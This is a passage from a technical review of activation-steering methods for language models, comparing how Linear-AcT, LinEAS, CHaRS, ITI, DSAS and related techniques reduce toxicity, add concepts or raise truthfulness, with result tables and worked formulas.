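| ActAdd | 0.5 | 3.96% | 13.43% | 14.69 | 53.0% |
| AurA | – | 2.12% | 9.04% | 14.18 | 53.0% |
| ITI | 8 | 0.74% | 5.36% | 14.90 | 52.6% |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 1 | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | – | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| ActAdd | 0.3 | 5.57% | 15.73% | 9.71 | 65.5% |
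| AurA | – | 1.90% | 8.12% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| ITI | 3 | 1.60% | 6.53% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 1 | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Linear-AcT reduces Gemma's toxicity rate by a factor of 7.5 and Llama's by a factor of 4.3. ActAdd, which relies on a single pair of prompts, barely reduces toxicity.

The advantage over ITI is less certain. On Gemma, the toxicity classifier's rates correspond to about 28 toxic texts in 5,000 for Linear-AcT and 37 for ITI, a gap that chance could explain. The judge's results show a clearer advantage for Linear-AcT on Gemma but none on Llama. ITI also lowers Gemma's MMLU score by only 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 for Linear-AcT. The comparison uses the version of ITI that steers along the normal of its linear classifier, which Li and colleagues had found weaker than steering along the mean difference.

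AcT's more convincing advantage is that it needs less tuning. ITI worked well only on the attention layers, where its best strength was 8 on Gemma and 3 on Llama. On Gemma's feed-forward layers, ITI left the toxicity rate at 4.50%, while Linear-AcT lowered it to 1.30%. AcT's best strength was 1 in nearly every case. The exception was Llama's feed-forward layers, where Linear-AcT's best strength within the perplexity limit was 0.8, and the MMLU score still fell by 3.4 points.

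### Why the plain mean shift does as well

Mean-AcT removes as much toxicity as Linear-AcT on both models and degrades Gemma slightly less. So matching the spread of the activations, the main theoretical reason for using Linear-AcT, has no measurable benefit on this task.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues plotted the distributions of selected units' activations. Linear-AcT changed the spread as intended, and its mapped values overlapped closely with the non-toxic ones. ITI moved some units much too far and others hardly at all. But matching the non-toxic activations more closely evidently doesn't necessarily make the text less toxic.

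A result in *Representation Surgery* (2024) suggests why: once the means of two sets of activations match, no classifier that uses only a weighted sum of the activations can tell the sets apart better than by guessing. A more complex classifier may still succeed, because the sets can still differ in spread and other features. If the later layers detect hostility mostly through weighted sums, correcting the means would remove most of what they respond to. This explanation is only partial, since those layers are not linear.

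The practical details seem to matter more than the spread. Applying CAA at every layer left the same Gemma model barely better than guessing on MMLU. Mean-AcT also adds full mean differences at many layers, but Gemma still scores 51.6%. Mean-AcT averages over tokens, checks the range, and acts on the normalisation layers after each attention and feed-forward part. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues tentatively suggest that the maps are more reliable there because the activations have a regular scale.

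### Making a model write about football

Linear-AcT differs more from the mean shift when the aim is to add a concept. The researchers chose seven concepts, including football, clouds and flowers. For each, the target sentences contained the concept and the source sentences were about other things. They generated 500 texts with Gemma 2 2B at each strength, and used Llama3-8B-instruct to judge whether each text referred to the concept.

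With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most at a strength of about 1, where the judge's median score was 0.87 out of 1 and the text's perplexity was 8.5, which the researchers consider acceptable. Above 1, the text quickly got worse and the concept appeared less often. The formula makes this plausible, because strengths above 1 can flatten or reverse the differences between inputs.

The mean shift worked best at a strength of about 2.5, so its full length was not enough here. ITI did about as well as Linear-AcT at a strength of 5, but its best strength for toxicity on the same layers had been 8. A fixed vector can therefore match Linear-AcT on this task, but only after a search for the right strength, which Linear-AcT largely avoids.

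The printed examples, which all continue "Once upon a time", also show a change that the judge's score does not measure. As the strength increases, the text shifts from a story that includes the concept to something like an encyclopaedia entry about it. At a strength of 0.5, the football example is about a woman named Sarah who plays soccer on Saturday mornings, while at 1 it becomes a short history of football on television. The flower and cloud examples change in a similar way. Someone who wanted a story about football would probably prefer the lower setting.

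### Making answers more truthful

For TruthfulQA, the researchers used the multiple-choice version, in which the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. They chose the strengths of ITI and ActAdd so that MMLU accuracy stayed about as high as with AcT.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 21.1% | 25.5% |
| ActAdd | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| ITI | 24.5% | 30.1% |
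| Mean-AcT | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.0% | 33.2% |

Linear-AcT gains 5 percentage points on Gemma and nearly 8 on Llama. Apple's web page about the paper mistakenly describes these as 4.9-fold and 7.5-fold increases. Most of the gain again comes from the mean shift. Rescaling adds about one point on Gemma, or roughly eight more correct answers out of 817, and only a third of a point on Llama.

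The choice of layers mattered more here than it did for toxicity. The best set of layers does not carry over from task to task, though a strength of 1 may. In the table, the two AcT methods steer all normalisation layers. ITI did best on the feed-forward layers of both models, while ActAdd did best on Gemma's feed-forward layers and Llama's attention layers. When the researchers steered only the normalisation layers that had worked best for reducing Gemma's toxicity, Linear-AcT reached 22.5%, less than ITI's 23.2% on the same layers.

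### What separate maps for each unit miss

Linear-AcT maps each unit separately, so it can't correct differences in how units vary together. Suppose that toxic sentences give two units the activations $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, while non-toxic sentences give $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. The two sets have no point in common, but each unit takes the values 0 and 2 in both, so Linear-AcT leaves the activations unchanged.

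The method can stretch and shift the cloud of activations but can't rotate it. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, makes this criticism and compares the method with a full-matrix map, $T(z) = Wz + b$, in which each output can depend on every unit in the layer.

For bell-shaped distributions, there is an exact formula for the best map of this kind. *Representation Surgery* proposes matching the covariances, which describe how units vary together, as well as the means. With source and target covariance matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$, the map is

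$$T(x) = m_b + W(x - m_a), \qquad W \Sigma_a W^\top = \Sigma_b,$$

where $W$ is the unique symmetric, positive definite matrix that satisfies the second equation. With a single unit, $W$ is just the ratio $\sigma_b / \sigma_a$.

For a layer of Gemma 2 2B with 2,304 activations, Linear-AcT has 4,608 parameters, while a full matrix alone has 5.3 million entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred sentences. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues give this as a reason for treating each activation separately, and list joint distributions and non-linear maps as future work.

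### Clusters within a concept

A straight line also fits poorly if a distribution has several peaks. The researchers say that the activations of current models mostly have one. But this describes each unit separately, and activations can form clusters in the full space even if every unit has only one peak. Toxic text could plausibly contain such clusters, since a threat and a racial slur have little in common apart from being abusive.

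Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, present a method called CHaRS that gives different clusters different steering vectors. It works as follows:

1. Divide the source activations into $K$ clusters with centres $a_i$, and the target activations into $K$ clusters with centres $b_j$.
2. Use optimal transport to compute a plan $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the share of all activations that should move from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$.
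3. For each pair of clusters, compute the vector $v_{ij} = b_j - a_i$.
4. During generation, add a weighted average of these vectors to each activation $x$, giving more weight to nearby source clusters.

In symbols, with strength $\lambda$,

$$x' = x + \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, k_i(x)\, v_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, k_i(x)}, \qquad k_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - a_i \rVert^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

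The number $s$ controls how quickly the influence of a cluster fades with distance.

For example, let the source clusters have centres $(0, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$, and the target clusters $(0, 3)$ and $(10, -3)$. The overall means are the same, so a mean shift does nothing. Linear-AcT can't solve the problem either, because the second unit has to go up or down depending on the value of the first. With a small $s$, CHaRS moves activations near the first cluster up by 3 and those near the second down by 3.

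Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using the same classifier as the Apple experiments.

| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, Linear-AcT | Toxic, CHaRS | Wikipedia perplexity, Linear-AcT → CHaRS | MMLU, Linear-AcT → CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% | 14.62 → 15.06 | 51.8% → 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% | 9.32 → 9.85 | 64.6% → 64.5% |
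| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% | 10.36 → 10.61 | 73.7% → 73.4% |

The largest improvement is on Qwen2.5-7B, where CHaRS leaves 43% less toxicity than Linear-AcT. Perplexity is higher than with Linear-AcT for all three models, and Gemma loses another point on MMLU, although the paper claims that CHaRS does not reduce general language ability compared with Linear-AcT. CHaRS may be a stronger intervention, possibly because its formula has no range check and so it also moves the extreme activations that Linear-AcT leaves alone. Trade-off curves over several intervention strengths would be needed to test this.

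Linear-AcT also did worse here than in the original experiments. It cut Llama's toxicity rate by a factor of 2.5, compared with 4.3 in the results of Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues. CHaRS cut it by a factor of 3.9, which is less than 4.3. The prompts and settings may differ, so this doesn't show that CHaRS is worse, but it makes the 43% less impressive.

The comparison also lacks a plain mean shift, which is the method CHaRS is meant to improve on. If all clusters get the same weight $k_i(x)$, the clusters stop mattering. The rows of $P$ add up to the sizes of the source clusters, $p_i$, and the columns to the sizes of the target clusters, $q_j$. The added vector is then

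$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}(b_j - a_i) = \sum_j q_j b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i = m_b - m_a,$$

which is the ordinary mean difference.

This may be close to what happens in practice. Abdullaev and colleagues set $s$ to the median squared distance between the activation and the cluster centres. Taken literally, this definition makes $s$ very large. For two clusters at squared distances of 100 and 200, $s$ would be 150 and the weights would be almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.996.

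In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) tested CHaRS against the missing baseline on Gemma 2 2B and Granite-3.1-2B, a small model from IBM. CHaRS was statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT in all eight comparisons he specified in advance. He also found the weights stayed close to the values at which the clusters make no difference.

Clusters did help when Makarov used a plan that matched them more strictly. With 32 clusters, toxicity was 37% to 39% lower than with the mean shift on Gemma and 51% to 61% lower on Granite. He measured this at a strength of 3, where the mean shift already removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity. The improvement also appeared with two other classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma. It remained when he compressed the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits each, a common way to run them on cheaper hardware.

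Adjusting the spread has not helped so far, even with clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues gave each cluster its own spread for every unit, on a different steering task with Qwen2.5-7B. The success rate fell from 95% to 87% with five clusters, and from 91% to 86% with one. They suggest they had too few examples to estimate the spreads well.

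## Training the maps of all layers together

Linear-AcT fits its maps from the bottom of the model upwards, so each map accounts for the maps below it but not for the layers above it. *LinEAS* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025, final version) describes such locally fitted maps as crude because they can cause unintended shifts in higher layers when the model processes new text. Like Linear-AcT, the paper's method, linear end-to-end activation steering (LinEAS), gives every unit a multiplier and an added number, but it trains the maps of all chosen layers at once.

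Looking ahead to later layers is useful because a straight line for each unit usually leaves some error, which the next layer can magnify. If every map reproduced its target perfectly, the next layer would receive exactly the activations that non-toxic text produces, and looking ahead would be unnecessary. Suppose a unit has source values $(0, 1, 2)$ and target values $(0, 0, 3)$. Linear-AcT's formula gives $\omega = 1.5$ and $\beta = -0.5$, which turns the source values into $(-0.5, 1, 2.5)$, with a total squared error of 1.5. If the next layer computes $10 \cdot \max(0, x - 2)$, the target values produce $(0, 0, 10)$, but the mapped values produce $(0, 0, 5)$.

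With $\omega = 1.8$ and $\beta = -0.6$, the mapped values would be $(-0.6, 1.2, 3)$. The error at the first layer rises to 1.8, but the next layer's output is exactly right. Linear-AcT could also correct that output by doubling it with a second map. But it would need a large change at one layer to make up for a small error at the previous layer, and it would have fitted both maps to the same few sentences.

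### One training step

Before training starts, LinEAS runs the non-toxic sentences through the unmodified model and records one value per sentence for each unit. Unlike Linear-AcT's target values, these stay fixed when the maps below them change. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of toxic sentences through the model with the current maps in place, and record the activations after each map.
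2. For each unit, sort the toxic values and the non-toxic values, and pair them by rank.
3. Average the squared differences within the pairs, and add up these averages over all units and layers.
4. Use backpropagation to find how the total depends on each $\omega$ and $\beta$, and move each of them slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The average in step 3 is the squared *Wasserstein distance* between the two sets of values, which is the least average squared movement that turns one set into the other. With $n$ sentences in each set, the total is

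$$C = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{\ell j(i)} - b_{\ell j(i)}\right)^2,$$

where $a_{\ell j(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest toxic value of unit $j$ at layer $\ell$, after the map, and $b_{\ell j(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest non-toxic value.

Take the earlier unit with source values $(0, 2, 4)$ and target values $(1, 2, 3)$, and start from $\omega = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which changes nothing. The squared distance is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. Its derivatives are

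$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \omega} = \frac{2}{3}\left(0 \cdot (-1) + 2 \cdot 0 + 4 \cdot 1\right) \approx 2.67, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial \beta} = \frac{2}{3}\left(-1 + 0 + 1\right) = 0.$$

The *learning rate* sets the size of each step. The code that Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) published with *LinEAS* sets it to 0.1 for toxicity, so the first step lowers $\omega$ by 0.27, to 0.73, and leaves $\beta$ at 0. The values become roughly $(0, 1.5, 2.9)$, and the squared distance falls to 0.43. Further steps lower $\omega$ to 0.5 and raise $\beta$ to 1. Linear-AcT gives the same result, because the two methods minimise the same quantity when there is only one layer.

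They differ once there are several layers. A change to the first layer's map alters the activations at every later layer, so its derivative includes a term for each of them:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \omega_1} = \frac{\partial C_1}{\partial \omega_1} + \frac{\partial C_2}{\partial \omega_1} + \dots + \frac{\partial C_L}{\partial \omega_1}.$$

Linear-AcT uses only the first term. To compute the others, LinEAS has to trace the error back through the frozen layers in between, so training takes minutes rather than seconds. For toxicity, the published code repeats the training step 1,000 times, with all 32 toxic sentences in each batch.

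LinEAS makes the activations of toxic sentences resemble those of non-toxic ones, in the hope that the model's output will then be less toxic. The total does not measure the text the model writes, so training requires no toxicity classifier.

Users can still set the strength $\lambda$, but training teaches the maps to work together only at full strength. At $\lambda = 0.5$, each map receives activations that differ from those in training, because the maps below it have moved the activations only halfway.

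### Setting small changes to zero

Most units probably need little or no change. To leave these alone, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues add a penalty, a *sparse group lasso*, to the total:

$$R = \gamma_1 \sum_\ell \left(\lVert \omega_\ell - 1 \rVert_1 + \lVert \beta_\ell \rVert_1\right) + \gamma_G \sum_\ell \sqrt{d_\ell}\left(\lVert \omega_\ell - 1 \rVert_2 + \lVert \beta_\ell \rVert_2\right).$$

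Here $\omega_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$ contain the values of $\omega$ and $\beta$ for all $d_\ell$ units in layer $\ell$. A unit with $\omega = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ is unchanged and adds nothing to either sum. The first sum adds up the absolute sizes of the individual changes, so minimizing it tends to limit how many units change. The second uses the overall length of each layer's changes, so minimizing it tends to leave whole layers unchanged. The factor $\sqrt{d_\ell}$ adjusts for differences in layer size.

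Ordinary gradient steps would make many changes very small but hardly ever exactly zero. LinEAS therefore follows each gradient step with a shrinking step. If $u$ is a change, meaning either $\omega - 1$ or $\beta$, the shrinking step replaces it by

$$u' = \text{sign}(u)\,\max(|u| - \tau, 0),$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate times $\gamma_1$. With $\tau = 0.01$, a change of 0.30 shrinks to 0.29, while a change of 0.006 becomes exactly zero. A change can survive only if the gradient steps keep pushing it away from zero faster than the shrinking pulls it back.

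The layer penalty works the same way, but on all of a layer's changes together, treated as one vector. With a threshold of 0.1, every change shrinks by 5% if the vector's length is 2 and becomes zero if its length is 0.08. The user still decides which layers may receive a map, but training can remove maps that contribute too little.

### Toxicity with 32 examples

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tested the method with 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. In the first version of their paper, they compared it with ITI and Linear-AcT on four models, using the type of layer that suited each method best. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, the doctoral thesis of co-author Maiorca (2026), presents the later conference version. The LinEAS results for Qwen2.5-7B in the table come from the thesis and differ slightly from the original toxicity rates of 1.88% and 15.39%.

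| Model and method | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic, TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 4.00% | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.0% |
| ITI | 1.17% | 7.15% | 14.00 | 52.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.76% | 14.78 | 52.4% |
| LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.02% | 15.46 | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 4.30% | 18.62% | 8.49 | 48.3% |
| ITI | 2.83% | 15.18% | 7.71 | 48.5% |
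| Linear-AcT | 2.23% | 11.08% | 8.67 | 47.7% |
| LinEAS | 2.30% | 12.09% | 8.38 | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, unsteered | 3.00% | 23.09% | 13.67 | 61.0% |
| ITI | 1.87% | 18.16% | 12.39 | 60.9% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50% | 13.88% | 13.88 | 60.1% |
| LinEAS | 1.07% | 12.70% | 14.10 | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 3.92% | 25.16% | 10.67 | 74.3% |
| ITI | 2.97% | 20.68% | 9.56 | 74.2% |
| Linear-AcT | 2.25% | 16.04% | 10.77 | 73.6% |
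| LinEAS | 1.95% | 14.95% | 10.91 | 73.7% |

The best result is on Gemma, where LinEAS cuts the toxicity rate on RealToxicityPrompts 5.5-fold, to 0.73%. ITI's rate there was 1.17%, but it varied so much between runs that the difference may not be real. The methods differ more clearly on the harder TET prompts, where LinEAS gives about 100 toxic replies to 2,546 prompts, compared with about 180 for ITI and 200 for Linear-AcT.

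On DeepSeek-7B, LinEAS is no better than Linear-AcT. On the two Qwen models, it leads on TET by about one percentage point, roughly the variation between runs. So Gemma is the only model on which LinEAS clearly beats Linear-AcT at the layers preferred for Linear-AcT. Maiorca reports three models and leaves out DeepSeek-7B, which makes LinEAS look more consistent than it did in the first version.

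LinEAS reduces utility only slightly, lowering MMLU accuracy by at most one point and raising perplexity by at most 0.7. The largest perplexity rise is on Gemma, where Linear-AcT leaves perplexity unchanged. Part of LinEAS's advantage there may therefore come from steering harder, but one setting per method isn't enough to tell how much. ITI might also have tolerated a higher strength, since it lowers Wikipedia perplexity on all four models and hardly affects MMLU.

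### Fewer examples and less searching

The table understates one advantage of LinEAS. Linear-AcT did best overall on the output layers of the attention parts, but a user would have to discover that by testing. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues also ran both methods on each type of layer, again with 32 sentences per set. These are the toxicity rates on TET from the first version of the paper:

| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT, normalisation layers | LinEAS, normalisation layers | Linear-AcT, attention outputs | LinEAS, attention outputs |
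|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.39% | 7.32% | 4.02% | 7.76% | 8.78% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.62% | 24.29% | 12.09% | 11.08% | 8.46% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.09% | 25.51% | 12.70% | 13.88% | 12.03% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.16% | 20.57% | 15.39% | 16.04% | 13.58% |

On the normalisation layers, Linear-AcT makes two of the four models more toxic than without steering. LinEAS reduces toxicity in all eight cases. This fits the argument for joint training, because a map that disturbs later layers raises the total that LinEAS minimises, so training corrects it.

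Some of the low toxicity rates come with a larger drop in MMLU accuracy. On the attention outputs, LinEAS lowers it by two points for DeepSeek and by nearly three for Qwen2.5-7B. Layer type also still matters for Gemma, where LinEAS does worse than Linear-AcT on the attention outputs but much better on the normalisation layers.

With more data, LinEAS loses most of its lead. With 1,024 sentences per set, Gemma's toxicity rates on RealToxicityPrompts and TET were 0.30% and 2.68% under ITI, compared with 0.95% and 3.46% under LinEAS. ITI also had lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy. On the other three models, Linear-AcT's toxicity rates on TET were 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower than LinEAS's. The first version of the paper claims, contrary to its own figures, that LinEAS beats all other methods on TET by a large margin in this setting.

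A plausible reason is that a unit's map picks up a lot of chance variation when it is fitted alone to 32 sentences. Joint training limits the harm by penalising the effects on later layers, but with a thousand sentences there is less chance variation to correct. LinEAS is therefore most useful to someone with few examples and no time to search for the right layers. Even on Gemma's TET prompts, LinEAS with 32 sentences per set did better than Linear-AcT with 1,024 (4.02% against 6.08%).

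### One unit in a hundred

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tested how many units the maps need to change by raising the weight of the penalty from 0 to 0.1 on Qwen2.5-7B. Without the penalty, training changes practically every unit. With it, they could reduce the share to about 1%, or roughly 1,000 of the approximately 100,000 units that LinEAS can change in this model. Toxicity stayed about as low as without the penalty, while perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved. With 1,024 sentences per set, the same trade-off held when the maps changed between 1% and 5% of the units.

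The length of training also mattered. After 100 steps, the maps had barely reduced toxicity. By 10,000 steps, utility had gradually worsened, which the researchers attribute to overfitting, as the maps match the 32 sentences ever more closely, including their accidental features. A user therefore has to choose when to stop training and how strong to make the penalty, but has less need to search for which layers to steer or how strongly to steer them.

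If two units carry nearly the same information, changing either may be enough, and the penalty discourages changing both. Another set of sentences might also lead to a different selection, so we can't conclude that toxicity resides in these 1,000 units.

LinEAS selects units by how changing them affects activations in the same layer and later ones, whereas AurA selects them by how well they detect toxicity. LinEAS's criterion is still indirect, because it doesn't involve the generated text.

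The layer penalty made the choice of layers more consistent. For five everyday concepts in Gemma 2 2B, such as "night" and "football", training with strong layer penalties repeatedly selected the same layers, mostly those at positions 14 to 16 when the maps changed few units per layer, and positions 5, 8 and 9 when they changed many. In a separate test, the researchers compared maps for pairs of words whose relatedness people had rated. Maps tended to be more similar for words that people rated as more closely related, and this correlation was strong when training included the penalty.

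### Two concepts in one text

A user may want several changes at once, such as a story about football that takes place at night. The easiest way would be to train a separate map for each concept and apply the maps one after the other. The first version of the LinEAS paper tests this with the concepts day, night, elephant, football and fishing.

A larger Gemma model wrote 50 sentences for each concept and 50 about general situations. The researchers trained one set of maps per concept with each method, then combined the maps in pairs, in both orders. At each layer, the second concept's map acts on the output of the first,

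$$T_{12}(a) = T_2(T_1(a)).$$

Gemma 2 2B wrote 200 continuations of "Once upon a time" for each setting, and Qwen-7B-Instruct judged which concepts appeared in them.

| Measure | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|
| One map: the text contains its concept | 82% | 73% |
| Two maps: the text contains both concepts | 1.3% | 19% |

Linear-AcT is better than LinEAS at adding a single concept, but it almost always fails to add two. If the maps did not interfere and the concepts appeared independently, both concepts would appear in about $0.82^2 \approx 67\%$ of Linear-AcT's texts and $0.73^2 \approx 53\%$ of LinEAS's. Both methods are well below these rates, although some pairs are harder than the estimates suggest, since a very short story may not have room for both day and night. Asking the model in the prompt to mention both concepts worked 17% of the time.

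The concept counts also don't reflect how bad some texts are. For fishing and elephants, the judge found both concepts in 25 of the 200 LinEAS texts and in 2 of the Linear-AcT texts. In one of the LinEAS texts, a man fishing in a river gives a thirsty baby elephant some water. Both of those Linear-AcT texts are garbled fragments about a bull and a river. The judge could also be lenient, as when it accepted a Linear-AcT text for "night" and "football" that describes a drive through the woods at sunset, then a race, and finally a ball heading for the goal.

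### Why the maps interfere

The formula for two affine maps shows one cause:

$$T_2(T_1(a)) = \omega_2\omega_1 a + \omega_2\beta_1 + \beta_2.$$

The order of two maps can matter because the second rescales everything that the first added. Suppose the football map for some unit is $0.5a + 3$ and the night map is $0.5a + 1$. For an ordinary activation of 2, the football map gives 4, while the night map leaves it at 2. Applying football and then night gives 3, so half of the football shift is lost. Applying night first gives 4, which keeps the whole shift.

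In either order, the combined multiplier is 0.25. Two activations that were 4 apart end up 1 apart, so the unit carries much less information about the rest of the story. Over many units and layers, that could easily produce the kind of fragments seen in Linear-AcT's output.

Plain steering vectors avoid these two problems because their multipliers are 1, so the shifts just add up. But the shifts can still cancel if one concept raises a unit's activation and the other lowers it, or together push the activation far outside its usual range.

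Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues expected sparse maps to combine better, because two maps that change different units at a layer don't rescale each other there. The sparsity penalty raised the share of texts with both concepts only slightly, from 16% to 19%, and most of the improvement over Linear-AcT was present without it. Strong layer penalties also tend to select the same layers for different concepts, so the maps may still overlap more than expected from their small number of units.

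Interference also occurs between layers. Training fits the football maps in the upper layers to activations changed by the football maps below them, but in the combined model the night maps change those activations too. Training one concept's maps together can't account for this, because the other concept's maps are absent during training.

The test applied both maps at full strength. Weaker settings might reduce the interference, particularly for Linear-AcT, whose single maps have the stronger effect. Another option is to train a single set of maps on texts that contain both concepts, but a library of 100 concepts has 4,950 pairs, and each would need its own examples and training run. The experiment covers only two concepts at a time, in short stories by one small model. It doesn't combine a map that adds a subject with one that reduces toxicity, which is probably the most useful combination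 for a developer.

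## Deciding when and how strongly to intervene

Most of the interventions described so far act on every input, although most inputs need no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues show how this can change the response to a harmless prompt. They steered a language model away from bananas, their stand-in for toxic content, using sentences about bananas as the source set and refusals as the target set. Given "Once upon a time", the unsteered model began a story about an old man in a forest and his two sons, with no mention of bananas. With CAA it wrote about a programming class instead, with ITI it wrote computer code, and with LinEAS it described an ancient Chinese text.

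The usual utility tests detect this damage to harmless text because Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions are nearly all harmless. A method that changed only toxic text would barely change either score, so developers could use a higher strength where steering is needed.

### Three ways to spare harmless inputs

The simplest way is to turn steering either on or off for each input. CAST (conditional activation steering) compares an input's activations with a *condition vector*, a direction that distinguishes inputs that need steering from those that don't. It adds the steering vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who compared CAST with their own method, point out that once CAST turns steering on, it stays on for the whole reply.

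The results then depend on how well the switch detects toxic inputs. Setting it up involved searching many thresholds and combinations of up to three layers, which took 30 minutes to an hour. The best switches had F1 scores of 70% to 73%, a measure that combines the share of toxic inputs the switch catches with the share of inputs it flags that are toxic. These scores are not impressive, because a switch that is always on scores 67% if half the examples are toxic.

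MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention) varies the strength instead. It uses a linear classifier that estimates the probability $p(a)$ that an activation $a$ belongs to the unwanted behaviour, and finds the smallest change $v$ that brings this probability down to a limit $\alpha$:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(a + v) \le \alpha.$$

If the probability is already below the limit, $v$ is zero. Otherwise, $v$ is the smallest change needed, which points straight towards the classifier's boundary. Suppose $p(a) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot a + b)$, $\theta$ has length one, and the limit corresponds to a score $\theta \cdot a + b$ of 1. An activation with a score of 5 then moves by 4, one with a score of 2 moves by 1, and one with a score of 0.5 doesn't move. The direction is always perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which Li and colleagues had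 found to be a weaker steering direction than the mean difference.

AlphaSteer learns a matrix $M$ and adds a multiple of $Ma$ to the activation $a$. $M$ is chosen so that $Ma$ is close to zero for harmless inputs and points towards a refusal for harmful ones, so the method needs no separate switch. The drawback is that $M$ is large, with 5.3 million entries for a layer with 2,304 units. If the harmless set consists of 32 sentences with one averaged activation each, those activations span at most 32 of the 2,304 dimensions. $M$ can then map all 32 to exactly zero and still change the activations of a new harmless sentence.

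### A gate for every token

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) (Ferrando de las Morenas et al., December 2025, revised July 2026) adds a *gate* to an existing method such as CAA, ITI or LinEAS. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the existing method's map to apply to each token at each layer.

The gate comes from a small classifier:

1. Run the source set and the control set through the unmodified model. For toxicity, each has 32 sentences.
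2. At each chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of each sentence.
3. Train one logistic classifier per layer, with the label 1 for source sentences and 0 for control sentences.

For a token with activation $t$ at layer $\ell$, the gate is

$$h_\ell(t) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta_\ell \cdot t + b_\ell).$$

The target set affects the map but not the gate. In the banana experiment, the control sentences copy the structure of the source sentences. For example, the source set gives the scientific name of the banana plant, and the control set gives that of the domestic cat. The classifier therefore can't rely on sentence structure and has to use something specific to bananas.

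With 64 sentences and thousands of units, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups by chance. The researchers therefore first compress each averaged activation to five numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. This had little effect on accuracy but made training 40 to 57 times faster.

The gate then mixes the original activation with the steered one:

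$$T^{\text{DSAS}}_\ell(t) = (1 - h_\ell(t))\, t + h_\ell(t)\, T_\ell(t; \lambda).$$

Take the two-unit example from before, with the steering vector $(-2, 1)$ and a strength of 1. A harmless token has the activation $(1, 2)$ and a classifier score of −2.2, which gives a gate of 0.1. Its new activation is

$$0.9\,(1, 2) + 0.1\,(-1, 3) = (0.8, 2.1),$$

so it hardly moves, whereas the ungated vector would send it to $(-1, 3)$. A toxic token has the activation $(4, 1)$ and a score of 2.2, which gives a gate of 0.9. It moves most of the way to the steered value of $(2, 2)$:

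$$0.1\,(4, 1) + 0.9\,(2, 2) = (2.2, 1.9).$$

If steering at earlier layers has already moved a token away from the toxic region, the gate at the next layer is lower, so the token gets less steering there.

When DSAS gates the intervention, a strength of 1 is usually too low, even for LinEAS, whose maps should reach their target at exactly 1. The maps come from averages over whole sentences, and even a toxic sentence contains many harmless tokens, so the average understates how far the toxic tokens are from the rest. On Gemma 2 2B, the distance between clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic tokens was on average 2.84 times the distance between the average toxic and non-toxic sentences. The recommended maximum of 1 therefore doesn't apply with DSAS, and the researchers used a strength of 2 in several experiments.

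Some layers may not represent the behaviour well enough for a classifier to detect it. DSAS can skip layers whose classifier accuracy falls below a threshold, or multiply each layer's gate by $\max(2A - 1, 0)$, where $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. The second method turns off the intervention at layers where the classifier is at chance ($A = 0.5$) and keeps 80% of its strength where accuracy is 90%. Both methods gave much the same trade-off curves.

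The gate depends on the input, so it can't be merged into the model's weights as a plain affine map can. The resulting delay is small. With CAA and DSAS, Qwen2.5-1.5B generated text about 7% more slowly than without steering, and Qwen2.5-7B 4% to 7% more slowly. Most of this slowdown comes from the gate, since CAA alone adds only about 1% to 2%. Reading a single short prompt took up to 9% longer, but the difference almost disappeared when the larger model processed many prompts together.

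### Training the gate together with the map

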